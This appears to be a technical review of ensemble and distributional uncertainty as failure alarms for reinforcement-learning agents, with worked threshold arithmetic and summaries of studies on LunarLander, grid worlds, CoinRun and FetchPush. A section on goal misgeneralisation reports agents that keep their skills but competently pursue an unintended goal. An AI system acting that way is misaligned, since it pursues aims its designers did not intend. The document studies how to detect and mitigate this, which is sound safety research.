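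Charpentier and colleagues argue that an agent should keep earning high rewards when the environment changes slightly and become more uncertain as the change grows. No agent can cope with every new environment, so an agent should be most uncertain where it can't generalise. In a video of PostNet on LunarLander, the spacecraft avoided crashing when its observations were moderately distorted, though the agent's uncertainty rose as the spacecraft moved away from the landing zone. With four times the distortion, the uncertainty was much higher, especially just before the spacecraft crashed.

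PostNet's uncertainty depends on how close a state is to the training data, regardless of whether the policy works there. Disagreement within an ensemble could be a better guide to whether the policy generalises, because the networks will agree in a new state if they have all learned a rule that still holds there. But they will also agree if they have all learned the same wrong rule.

Stan's pole tests show how the two goals can conflict. With lengths of 0.45 and 0.55, the agent kept its balance and the width hardly changed, which is the desired result. With a length of 0.1, the agent still balanced the pole for all 500 steps, but the distribution was three times as wide as in training. Stan's rule, which flagged any increase above 0.01, would have stopped the agent even though it was balancing the pole. A threshold of 0.8 on the width itself would not have flagged the 0.1 pole, but would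 still have flagged poles of length 2 or more, which the agent couldn't reliably balance. However, choosing that threshold requires knowing where the agent fails.

Broader experience in training can reduce the conflict by making more situations familiar, which leaves fewer harmless changes for an alarm to flag. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple grid where the agent always started from one corner in training and from another in the test. Agents that explored by favoring actions they had rarely tried reliably found the best route from the new corner, while agents that explored with occasional random moves often didn't.

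### How well the two uncertainties separate

The formulas always divide the variance, but each part may still contain some of the other kind of uncertainty. In image classification, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 between the estimates of chance and ignorance from a standard decomposition (1 would mean an identical ordering). Some of this correlation is inevitable on the dataset used, because images with high uncertainty of one kind often have high uncertainty of the other. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested two common ways of separating the uncertainties and found that neither succeeded. It also warns that strong regularisation can cause a model's ignorance to be measured as chance.

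Chance also creates ignorance in reinforcement learning, because noisy returns take longer to average. After n independent pushes with return variance σ², the variance of the estimated mean is about σ²/n. On the sticky patch, where σ² is 100, the agent needs 10,000 pushes to know the mean as precisely as it would after 100 pushes on a surface where σ² is 1. The patch can therefore look less familiar than the other surface even if the agent has visited both equally often. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025), a paper on teams of agents, cites earlier work that added noise to an environment and used ensemble disagreement to find the noisy states. Its own method deliberately lets disagreement reflect both chance and ignorance.

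Errors in training are another source of width. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) audited three distributional methods on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Prasad looked for states in which the network predicted that the two best actions carried different kinds of risk, then restarted the game from saved copies of each state and ran each action 2,000 times to obtain the true distribution of returns.

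Among the largest 2 per cent of these predictions, the audit refuted between 40 and 95 per cent, depending on the method and game. It confirmed none of the 735 QR-DQN states it tested. In some Breakout states, the network predicted wide distributions even though the agent had already lost the ball and all 2,000 runs gave the same return. These states came from the agent's own play, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain the false risk. More training didn't fix the problem, which was fully present after 500,000 steps and still there after 3 million.

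The networks could learn real risks in a simpler setting. Prasad built a corridor where each step offered a choice between a safe reward and a coin toss with the same average, and the agent could see the size of the gamble. The audit confirmed that 97 per cent of the tested states were real risk trade-offs, so a faulty audit is an unlikely explanation for the MinAtar results.

Agents trained from different seeds made different false predictions, which affects the choice of formula for an alarm. When networks agree on the mean return but predict different false shapes for the return distribution, comparing their quantiles counts some of the difference as ignorance, while taking the variance between their means does not. The variance between means may therefore give fewer false alarms in familiar states, but it would miss unfamiliar states where only the shapes differ. This remains to be tested,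 because Prasad audited differences in risk between actions and not overall width.

Averaging five networks reduced the share of refuted predictions from 95 to 57 per cent on one game but only from 100 to 98 per cent on another. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead builds ensembles whose members represent return distributions in different ways, so that they generalise differently. Small ensembles of this kind explored difficult environments better than larger ones whose members all used the same representation. This is evidence that they measure ignorance better, but not that they estimate chance correctly.

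An engineer could apply Prasad's audit to FetchPush by restarting the simulator from familiar states. In the standard task, a fixed policy should produce the same return every time, so any variance within networks would be an error. The version by Pearce and colleagues adds noise to the actions, so each restart needs a new random seed. Prasad's first audit copied the random number generator along with the game, so every run repeated the same future and all the predicted risk appeared false.

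## From a wide distribution to an alarm and a response

An alarm has to turn the width of a value distribution into a decision about whether to intervene. The engineer picks a score that summarises the width, sets a threshold using familiar episodes, decides how to combine the scores of successive steps, and chooses what the robot does when the alarm goes off. A poor choice at any of these points can waste a good uncertainty estimate.

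### Choosing a score

An agent with four possible moves has four distributions, one for each move. The score could be the width of the distribution for the move the agent is about to make, or the mean or maximum of the four widths. The table gives invented standard deviations for two scenes. In both, the agent picks the first move.

| Scene | Widths of the four moves | Chosen move | Mean | Maximum |
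|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar push, with one move the agent has rarely tried | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 5.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Goal never met | 5, 6, 4, 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

A trained agent rarely makes obviously bad moves, so it may have little data about them, and the maximum width across moves can be large even in a familiar scene. Using the width for the chosen move avoids this problem. It also suits actor-critic agents, because the actor proposes only one move per step.

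The chosen action should also be checked because its value may be an overestimate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot with several learned skills and a language model that proposes which to use next. Some proposals were impossible, such as picking up the table, but the system selected some of them because their values were so high. To prevent this, the system rejected any proposal whose value had high variance across an ensemble.

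The same work also examined whether variance depends on the mean value, a concern on FetchPush because its value scale is nonlinear. For impossible proposals, the variance was similar at every mean value and about ten times as large as for familiar inputs, so one threshold per skill was enough. On FetchPush, an engineer may need a separate threshold for each range of mean values. But the mean is unreliable in an unfamiliar state, so an unfamiliar scene could fall in a range with a high threshold.

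### Setting the threshold

The estimated variance is noisy even when the method works perfectly. If the M networks' outputs are independent and normally distributed, the relative standard deviation of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}$$

which gives the 71 per cent mentioned earlier for five networks. To flag only 1 per cent of familiar readings, the threshold must then be 3.3 times the true familiar variance, or 2.4 times with ten networks. The table shows how many unfamiliar readings would exceed it, assuming for simplicity that all familiar states have the same true variance.

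| True variance of the unfamiliar case | Detected with 5 networks | Detected with 10 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the familiar variance | 35% | 61% |
| 9 times the familiar variance | 83% | 98% |

In practice familiar states differ in width, so the threshold would have to be higher and would miss more.

The theory of anchoring doesn't provide a usable threshold, so the engineer sets one by running the finished agent on episodes in familiar conditions, recording their scores and choosing a value near the top of the range. These episodes should be separate from the training data, because the networks may agree unusually well on transitions they were trained on.

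For this procedure, the widths only have to rank cases correctly. Suppose the alarm goes off when an episode's score exceeds all the scores from 100 held-out familiar episodes. Another familiar episode is equally likely to have any rank among the 101, so it has about a 1 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. This is an average over possible batches of held-out episodes. In about one batch in 20, the threshold is low enough that the true false alarm rate exceeds 3 per cent. With 1,000 episodes and a threshold at the tenth-highest score, the average is still about 1 per cent, but the rate exceeds 1.6 per cent in only one batch in 20.

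Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, set their threshold from 100 familiar runs. They describe it in the text as the 5th percentile of the variances, but in a caption as a 95 per cent confidence limit. The caption must be closer to what they intended, because a threshold at the 5th percentile would flag 95 per cent of familiar runs.

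Engineers can also set the threshold with examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* used 100,000 impossible combinations of state and action for each skill. This works well when engineers can list the likely mistakes in advance, but it doesn't show how the detector will handle kinds of unfamiliar input that nobody listed.

### Combining scores over an episode

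A false alarm rate of 1 per cent per step sounds low, but FetchPush has 50 steps per episode. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a familiar episode is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 39.5\%$$

If steps were independent, the rate per step would have to be about 0.02 per cent to bring the rate per episode down to 1 per cent. Real steps are far from independent, since the same networks evaluate a scene that changes little in a twenty-fifth of a second. If the readings were perfectly correlated, a rate of 1 per cent per step would produce a rate of only 1 per cent per episode. An engineer can account for the dependence between steps without estimating it by taking the highest score from each held-out episode and setting the threshold on those maxima.

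Averaging over several steps reduces noise, but only slightly if the errors persist from step to step. Suppose the variance estimates at any two steps of an episode have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging over all 50 steps then lowers the relative standard deviation only from 71 to about 63 per cent. Waiting for several high readings in a row has the same weakness. Both methods also delay the alarm. An average over ten steps can delay it by up to 0.4 seconds, long enough for a push to go wrong. An unfamiliar goal is visible from the first step, so there is little reason to wait for more readings if the ensemble reacts to it at all.

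### When unfamiliar episodes are rare

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90 per cent of unfamiliar episodes and 5 per cent of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 episodes, it would flag 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so only about 1.8 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The table shows how this share changes if the detection rate stays at 90 per cent.

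| Unfamiliar episodes | Alarms that are right, with 5% false alarms | Alarms that are right, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 47% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar episodes are. A published AUROC therefore can't show whether an operator would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

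Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 familiar episodes, even if the alarm never goes off in any of them. For FetchPush that is only 100 minutes of simulated movement, but with a physical robot, someone also has to put the box back after each episode.

In the example with 1.8 per cent, each correct alarm comes with about 56 false ones. That is acceptable if a correct alarm prevents more harm than 56 needless stops cause, which is plausible for an arm working near people but not for one pushing a box across an empty table.

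### The UBOOD experiments

The 2019 study by Sedlmeier and colleagues used a 12-by-4 grid divided by a wall with gaps. The agent received its own position, the target's position and the positions of the walls as three separate maps. In training, it started at a random position in the left half and had to reach a random target in the right half. It lost 1 point for each step and earned 100 for reaching the target. The researchers created unfamiliar cases by swapping the halves, so the agent started on the right and the target was on the left.

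They compared four estimators. Two used dropout, one with a fixed rate and one with learned rates (Concrete Dropout), and ran each input through the network ten times. The other two used bootstrap resampling with ten output heads on shared hidden layers, and one of them also had a fixed random prior network. Each transition had a 20 per cent chance of being available to any given head.

For both bootstrap versions, the average width of the distribution for the chosen actions fell during training in the familiar grid and was always higher in the mirrored one. The prior increased the gap. Neither dropout version separated the two grids consistently. Early in training the width was sometimes greater in the mirrored grid, but later it was greater in the familiar one. The curves were averages over 30 evaluation runs, so they don't show how often a single episode would have been misjudged.

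The mirrored grid is also an easy case. No target appeared in the left half during training, so 24 of the inputs in the target map were always zero. A simple check against a list of squares where the target had appeared would have detected every mirrored episode.

A second paper turned the idea into a classifier. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called it UBOOD and set its threshold at the mean uncertainty of the training samples plus one standard deviation:

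$$c = \overline{U_Q} + \sigma(U_Q)$$

They presented this as a first workable rule and suggested that more complex ones could replace it. The rule is too sensitive for an alarm that runs at every step. If the scores were variances of ten independent normal outputs with the same true variance, about 15 per cent of familiar readings would exceed the threshold. If the steps were also independent, nearly every 50-step episode would set off the alarm.

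The new grid tests moved the agent and target areas gradually instead of swapping them at once. In training, the agent started in columns 0 to 4 and the target in columns 7 to 11. Each successive test configuration moved the agent's starting area one column to the right and the target's one column to the left. The researchers also adapted LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, by moving the landing pad and adding its coordinates to the agent's inputs, which makes the task goal-conditioned, like FetchPush. The agent trained with pads in the upper left of the scene, and the five test configurations moved them step by step towards the lower right.

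The estimators were Concrete Dropout with 40 or 80 runs per input, and ten bootstrap heads with and without a prior. Each transition was available to each head with a probability of 70 or 100 per cent. At 100 per cent, every head trains on all the data, so the heads form an ordinary ensemble with shared hidden layers.

Sedlmeier and colleagues scored the classifier with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of unfamiliar samples that set off an alarm). A perfect score is 1. The table gives the range of scores reported over the five test configurations, except for the bootstrap result on LunarLander, where it gives the best single score.

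| Estimator | Grid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap heads, with or without a prior | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 (with a prior) |
| Concrete Dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The bootstrap uncertainty scores rose as the tests moved further from training, and the agent's return fell as its uncertainty rose. Dropout showed no such pattern. In one comparison on the grid, its uncertainty dropped sharply between the second and third configurations even though the return also dropped. The bootstrap kept its advantage over dropout when every head was trained on all the data, so resampling can't be the main reason for it.

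Part of the rise in the grid scores comes from how the test samples are labelled. In the first test configuration, 16 of the 25 combinations of starting column and target column also occur in training, but the evaluation counts every sample as unfamiliar. If all combinations are equally common and produce episodes of equal length, a perfect detector would flag at most 36 per cent of these samples and score about 0.53. If the familiar and unfamiliar sets were the same size, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, almost exactly the lowest bootstrap score. By the fifth configuration, no target columns overlap with those in training, so the score of 0.958 is much better evidence that the detector recognises unfamiliar states.

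The LunarLander score of 0.903 is also good evidence, since the pad was then entirely outside its training range. But a detector with this score could still raise many false alarms in practice. If precision and recall were both 0.903 on equally large sets of familiar and unfamiliar samples, about 10 per cent of the familiar samples would set off the alarm. At that rate, if only 1 sample in 1,000 were unfamiliar, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct.

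These results conflict with those of Charpentier and colleagues, whose ensemble of 80 networks detected random noise poorly. The tasks, networks and kinds of unfamiliar input all differed, so neither result shows how well an ensemble will do on a new task. Both of Sedlmeier's environments were deterministic, so random outcomes could not cause false alarms. The 2019 paper called the anchored ensembles of Pearce and colleagues a promising next step, but the 2020 paper didn't test them.

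A bachelor's thesis reports a complete failure. Sharma, in *Out of Distribution Detection in a DQN using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, trained agents to shoot a monster in the video game Doom and then changed the textures and the monster's appearance. Dropout reached an AUROC of 0.68. For an ensemble of five networks, the average standard deviation for the chosen action was 168.6 in the familiar scenes and 20.0 in the altered ones, the reverse of what an alarm needs. (The text gives its AUROC as 0.0009 and a table gives 0.09, but both are far below guessing.)

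Poor training probably explains the result. Killing the monster earned 101 points and ended the episode, so a standard deviation of 168.6 in familiar scenes means some networks predicted impossible returns. Sharma mentions difficulty getting separately trained networks to converge. A threshold set on familiar episodes would have been so high that the alarm would almost never have gone off. Checking that the widths are small in familiar states is therefore a sensible first test of any ensemble.

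### Refusing, stopping and handing over

An alarm can be used before the robot starts. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues used critic variance to decide whether a policy for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, was ready for use outside simulation. Their training method adds a term that pushes each critic away from its own bootstrapped target in deliberately altered simulations, so the critics' estimates tend to differ there. They then recorded ten runs of the real robot under a safe default policy and computed the critics' variance on the recordings.

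The first policy had trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body. The variance on the recordings exceeded the threshold, so the researchers didn't use that policy on the robot. They widened the range to 3 kg in each direction, trained briefly again and found the variance below the new threshold. The new policy walked on three surfaces for 60 seconds at a time and carried a 3 kg load without failing. However, the researchers report no hardware trial of the rejected policy, so the first warning may have been false. In simulation, they did run policies regardless of the warnings, and higher variance went with lower returns.

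Once a robot is moving, the simplest response to an alarm is to stop. FetchPush allows this because the gripper can stay where it is and the box will soon come to rest. A descending spacecraft can't stop safely and needs a backup controller. Calling a person works only if the system can wait. Someone who takes two seconds to respond would miss an entire FetchPush episode, so the arm would have to stop before calling.

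The choice also depends on the alarm's limits. A wide distribution doesn't show which action would be safer, and the distribution may stay narrow when the agent confidently pursues the wrong aim.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from capability failure, where the agent does nothing sensible. They consider it potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause outcomes that an incapable one could not.

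Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Moving right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and was apparently easier to learn.

Their formal definition has two conditions: the agent gets a low reward in the new environment, and on average its behaviour τ satisfies

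$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward would produce the behaviour, averaged over possible rewards. The right side is the behaviour's probability under a range of policies that don't necessarily pursue anything. The definition therefore requires the behaviour to look more like pursuit of a goal than like the output of an arbitrary policy.

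Langosco and colleagues also give two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, and there must be a substitute goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. An object's visible features can be such a substitute. When an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

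*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the change from training to deployment by the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from the substitute, which is α in training and a larger β in deployment. The greatest concern is when α is close to zero and β is close to one. Even a small α can help, though. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

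An ensemble trained without such levels may not detect the change. Suppose every FetchPush target in training lay to the right of the box. Each network could learn to assign high value to pushing right and largely ignore the target's coordinates. If a target then appeared on the left, the networks could all predict success for the wrong push, and the distribution would be narrow. Basing the alarm on the critic poses another problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic in CoinRun had learned different substitute goals, so the alarm might measure progress towards a goal the actor isn't pursuing.

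### When a CoinRun agent should ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could avoid this failure by asking for help. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end and an expert agent with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The expert chose the action at each step where the first agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold.

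The first five detectors used the probabilities that the agent assigned to its possible actions, for example by triggering a request for help when the highest probability was low. The researchers set the detectors' thresholds at percentiles of their scores on training levels. The agent did better with each of the five detectors than without help, and no detector was significantly better than the others.

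The requests came at the wrong time, however. The agent most often asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin and found nothing at the end, and rarely when the coin came into view. The overall rate of requests should also have risen in the altered levels if the agent had been more uncertain there overall, but it stayed about the same. A threshold set to flag 20 per cent of steps in training flagged about 20 per cent in the altered levels, and the same was true at other percentiles.

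Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. It did better than the action probabilities when it used the agent's internal features, but only slightly better with the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

But asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the action-based detectors and did about as well as Deep SVDD. The researchers suspect that random requests helped because they came throughout the level, including before the agent had passed the coin. A fair test of any alarm should therefore include random interventions at the same overall rate. Otherwise a detector can get credit for improvements that come only from more help.

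To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more systems directly on the altered levels to decide when to ask. Both greatly outperformed every other method. The system that received the raw image asked in 11.4 per cent of the steps where the coin was visible and in none of the others. The one that received only the first agent's internal features asked more often without a visible coin (13.4 per cent) than with one (6.1 per cent), and mostly near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. A detector that relies on those features can't react to a misplaced coin, whatever its threshold.

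The agents in this experiment used a method that trains the policy directly, and none of the detectors was an ensemble of value networks. Such an ensemble might have reacted differently, but with the coin always at the end during training, representing the coin would have been no more useful to value networks than to the policy.

A larger follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), supports the doubts about existing detectors. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including five simulated manipulation tasks, and penalized each step of help. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was again among the strongest methods.

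The follow-up also addresses how to set a threshold when neither the expert nor the new environment is available. The researchers trained a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks, had the original agent act as the expert on familiar tasks, and chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. Choosing the threshold with full access to the real test conditions worked only slightly better in most environments. By contrast, replacing the candidate rules for asking with ones trained on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. For these methods, the signal and the simple rules built on it seem to limit performance more than the choice of threshold does. The researchers left out environments where they couldn't make the weaker copy match the agent's real performance closely enough.

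### Learning to be cautious

An agent can also learn when to ask for help without a separate alarm. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of networks to predict each action's immediate reward rather than its long-run value. To choose a policy, their algorithm repeatedly draws N of these networks, averages the k lowest reward predictions and adjusts the policy to do better under that average. The policy is fitted to the average prediction when k equals N, and to nearly the worst case when k = 1 and N = 20.

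In the first task, the agent received an image of a handwritten digit and chose among 11 actions. Ten stood for the digits and earned 1 point if correct. The eleventh always earned 0.25 points and served as a request for help, though the agent wasn't told this. The researchers then showed it images of clothes and letters. The table gives the share of images for which the 1-of-20 policy asked for help.

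| Images | Policy computed for each image separately | Policy computed for all images together |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 89% | up to 29% |
| Letters | 68% | about 6% at most |

The cautious 1-of-20 policy asked for help with less than 2 per cent of familiar digits. In the separate-image test, it asked 46 times as often about clothes and 69 times as often about letters as an agent that relied on ordinary predictions. The letters it didn't ask about usually resembled digits, such as "o" or "s". The results are much weaker when all images are handled together, because the algorithm then prepares for networks that are pessimistic on average rather than about a particular image.

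Other tasks had no action that was always safe. In one, an extra input indicated when help was available, and asking at other times brought a penalty. The cautious policies asked often when help was available and never when it wasn't. In a driving task, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, but afterward they appeared on the road itself. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others almost always drove at full speed.

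Preparing for the worst made the agent ask for help more often only when it had enough training data. With 1 per cent of the digit images and some noise in the rewards, it made no such difference, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking for help, the eleventh action, gave a small but reliable reward. With 10 per cent of the images, the effect was stronger than with all of them.

The same principle could apply to action values on FetchPush. In the earlier example, five networks estimated the value of a push. Suppose an engineer adds a help action that ends the episode with a fixed return of −25, and the networks have learned this value. For the familiar push, even the lowest estimate, −13, is better than −25, so the agent pushes. For the box far outside the training square, the mean estimate of −21 still favours pushing, but a cautious agent that averages the two lowest estimates,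 −41 and −30, gets −35.5 and asks for help.

This rule depends on both the width and the likely result. It would request help in a familiar but hopeless scene, which would not trigger an alarm based on width alone, and it would let the arm continue towards a new goal if even the pessimistic networks predicted success. The choice of k and N still determines how readily the agent asks for help, much as a threshold would.

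The published method isn't ready for such a task. The digit experiments used 2,000 reward networks, and the algorithm works with a table of states and must calculate each policy's value exactly. It also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is unsure only about rewards. On FetchPush, the reward is a simple function of the box's distance from the target, and the difficult question is whether the arm can get the box there.

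## Evidence from goal-conditioned manipulation tasks

Pearce and colleagues plotted value distributions for only one unfamiliar goal. Larger experiments, many with simulated robot arms, have used disagreement between value networks to choose practice goals and to guide learning from recorded data. These experiments show where the disagreement is large, but the robot never stops because of it, so they are indirect evidence about whether disagreement works as an alarm. Experiments in which a robot asks a person for help while it works test this more directly.

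### Choosing goals for practice

An agent learns little from goals it always reaches or never reaches. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, used disagreement to find goals in between. They trained three value networks alongside the agent, each with its own target network and its own random batches of the agent's experience. Before each episode, the procedure draws a set of candidate goals uniformly from the task's goal space and computes the standard deviation δ(g) of the three value estimates for each candidate. It then picks a goal with probability

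$$P(g) = \frac{\delta(g)}{\sum_{g'} \delta(g')}$$

The table illustrates the rule with invented values for three candidates.

| Candidate goal | Three value estimates | Standard deviation | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | −0.8, −1.0, −1.2 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Sometimes reached | −6, −18, −30 | 12 | 94% |
| Never reached | −49, −49.5, −50 | 0.5 | 4% |

The 18 test tasks included four with the simulated Fetch arm: moving the gripper to a target (FetchReach), pushing a box (FetchPush), picking up a box (FetchPickAndPlace), and sliding a puck to a target outside the arm's reach (FetchSlide). The main baseline used the same learning method and hindsight replay but sampled its practice goals uniformly. Choosing goals by disagreement sped up learning on most tasks, though uniform sampling was competitive on some. Zhang and colleagues present the gains as learning curves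 over five runs, so they are hard to quantify.

The method worked about as well with three networks as with ten in a maze task, and it made little difference whether the probability of choosing a goal was proportional to the standard deviation, its square or another increasing function of it. This robustness is useful for choosing practice goals but doesn't extend to alarms. A poor goal chosen because of a noisy estimate wastes one episode of practice, and at worst the procedure is no better than uniform sampling. An alarm based on equally noisy estimates would stop the arm needlessly or miss a failure.

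### Goals that every network rates as hopeless

If disagreement is greatest for goals of middling difficulty, it doesn't simply measure unfamiliarity. Zhang and colleagues mapped disagreement in two mazes during training. At first it was nearly uniform because the networks had random starting parameters. Later it concentrated at the edge of the area the agent could reach, and this edge moved outwards as the agent improved. They explain that random exploration sometimes takes the agent to a goal just beyond its usual range, so the networks' estimates for such goals vary more. They argue that the networks assign low values to much more distant goals, with little disagreement.

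Hindsight replay doesn't prevent this agreement. In this setup, it replaces the goal in about four of every five transitions and keeps the original goal in the rest. If the agent has never reached the original goal, every transition that keeps it has a reward of −1. With enough training, all three networks' estimates for that goal therefore approach −50, whatever their initial values. The networks agree because the goal is familiar from the agent's failed attempts, even though the agent can't reach it.

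The value scale also limits disagreement about very hard goals. If a distribution lies entirely between −50 and 0 and has mean μ, its standard deviation can't exceed

$$\sigma_{\max} = \sqrt{-\mu\,(50 + \mu)}$$

When values must lie between −50 and 0, the standard deviation across the networks' estimates can reach 25 if their mean is −25, but only 7 if their mean is −49. The estimates therefore can't vary much for goals rated almost hopeless, or for those where success is almost immediate, unless some networks produce impossible values. Part of the peak in standard deviation at middling difficulty comes from this limit and would appear even if the agent had equal experience with every goal.

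An alarm based only on the distribution's width would go off for the second goal in the table above, which the agent has practised and sometimes reaches, but miss the third, which it can't reach. Checking the mean value as well would catch the third goal. On FetchPush, 50 penalised steps have a value of −31.8, so if chance plays no part, any value below that predicts that the box won't arrive before the episode ends. An alarm could flag a scene if the mean is below −31.8 or the distribution is wide. The mean is trustworthy for the third goal because the networks learned it from failed attempts.

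The networks' disagreement is less trustworthy for an impossible goal the agent has never tried, such as a target 20 cm above the table on FetchPush. The networks may disagree about that goal, as they did about the "peculiar" goal in the experiment by Pearce and colleagues. Or they may have learned from other failures that distant targets are unreachable, and so agree on a low value that happens to be correct. The maze experiments don't show which is more likely, because Zhang and colleagues drew the candidate goals from the same goal space as the practice goals.

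The maps also describe an agent that is still learning. Once the agent has mastered every goal in its training range, disagreement may well be greatest outside that range, where an alarm should go off. If training stops earlier, the remaining half-mastered goals can cause false alarms. Anyone testing an alarm should therefore report the agent's success rate on familiar goals along with the false alarm rate.

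### Disagreement about the next state

Alverio, Katz and Barbu (2022), in *Query The Agent*, also chose practice goals by uncertainty but concluded that disagreement between value estimates measures it poorly. They tested their method, QTA, only in two-dimensional mazes, so the results are not direct evidence about the Fetch tasks. The paper is still relevant because it compares two signals from the same networks.

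QTA trains three critics and adds a small output layer to each, which predicts the next state from the critic's last hidden layer. The uncertainty of a state is the standard deviation of the three predictions, averaged over eight random actions. The reasoning is that a critic needs to represent the next state well to estimate the value, so disagreement about the next state should reveal a poorly trained critic.

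The procedure considers places the agent has already visited as possible goals, rescales their uncertainties to run from 0 to 1, and gives each a selection weight of

$$\max(626\,\epsilon - 591,\ 0)$$

where ε is the rescaled uncertainty. The weight is zero unless ε is above 0.944, so the agent practises only the most uncertain goals. For the first goal of an episode, QTA also discards candidates with very low mean values, because they may be out of reach. It therefore uses the level of the value to judge whether a goal is achievable and a separate signal to judge how uncertain the agent is.

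Over 12 runs per maze, QTA needed fewer steps to master the mazes than a method that picks rarely visited goals, although the gap narrowed in the longest mazes. The method by Zhang and colleagues was competitive in the easiest mazes but failed to solve many of the harder ones. When Alverio and colleagues changed QTA to use disagreement about the value instead of disagreement about the next state, it performed much worse. They attribute this to noise, since a value estimate combines errors in the reward, the next state and the next state's value.

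The design of the critics is another possible explanation. All three learn from the same target, which uses the lower of two randomly selected estimates, and sharing a target suppresses disagreement between value networks. Zhang and colleagues gave each network its own target. The comparison inside QTA is therefore unfair to value disagreement, but this can't explain the poor results of Zhang's full method in the harder mazes.

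Alverio and colleagues also added random noise to the uncertainty estimates and found that performance eventually collapsed, which they took as evidence that QTA relies on precise estimates. The largest noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. If they added it after rescaling, it was almost as large as the range of uncertainties that allow a goal to be selected (0.944 to 1), so some of the collapse may come from the steep selection rule. An alarm with a threshold that close to the top of the scale would be similarly sensitive to noise.

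An alarm based on disagreement about the next state would also miss some of the cases it is meant to detect. The box's next position depends on the push but not on the target, and Alverio and colleagues note that their predictor learns to ignore the goal. The alarm should therefore hardly react if only the target's coordinates are new. In a maze, QTA avoids this problem by treating the goal as a place where the agent might stand and computing the uncertainty there. To do the same in FetchPush, an engineer would have to invent a gripper position and velocities, because the goal specifies only the box's position.

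### Learning from recorded pushes

Fixed datasets make it easier to control which goals are unfamiliar, because the agent can't add its own experience. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, built a benchmark of 26 tasks this way, 17 of them with goals or starting positions missing from the data. In one pushing dataset, the box started and stayed on the right side of the table in all 5,000 recordings. The researchers then tested agents with the box, the target or both on the left. In another dataset, the box stayed within 15 cm of a central point, and the tests went beyond that distance. The reaching tasks used similar splits but only 200 recordings each.

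Their method, GOAT, learns by imitation but gives some recorded actions more weight than others. Actions that improved the estimated value count for more, and so do samples on which five value networks disagree. Each network has its own bootstrapped target. If δ̂ is the standard deviation of their estimates, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the uncertainty weight is

$$u = \min\big(\tanh(w\,\hat\delta) + 0.5,\ 1\big)$$

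Uncertainty can at most double a sample's weight. With w = 2.5, the setting for the left–right pushing tasks, the weight reaches its maximum when δ̂ is only 0.22. The reasoning is that disagreement is greatest where data are sparse, so the weights make the training data more uniform. Yang and colleagues prove that uniform data minimise the worst-case difference between the training distribution and an unknown test distribution, if the test distribution can't concentrate too heavily in one place.

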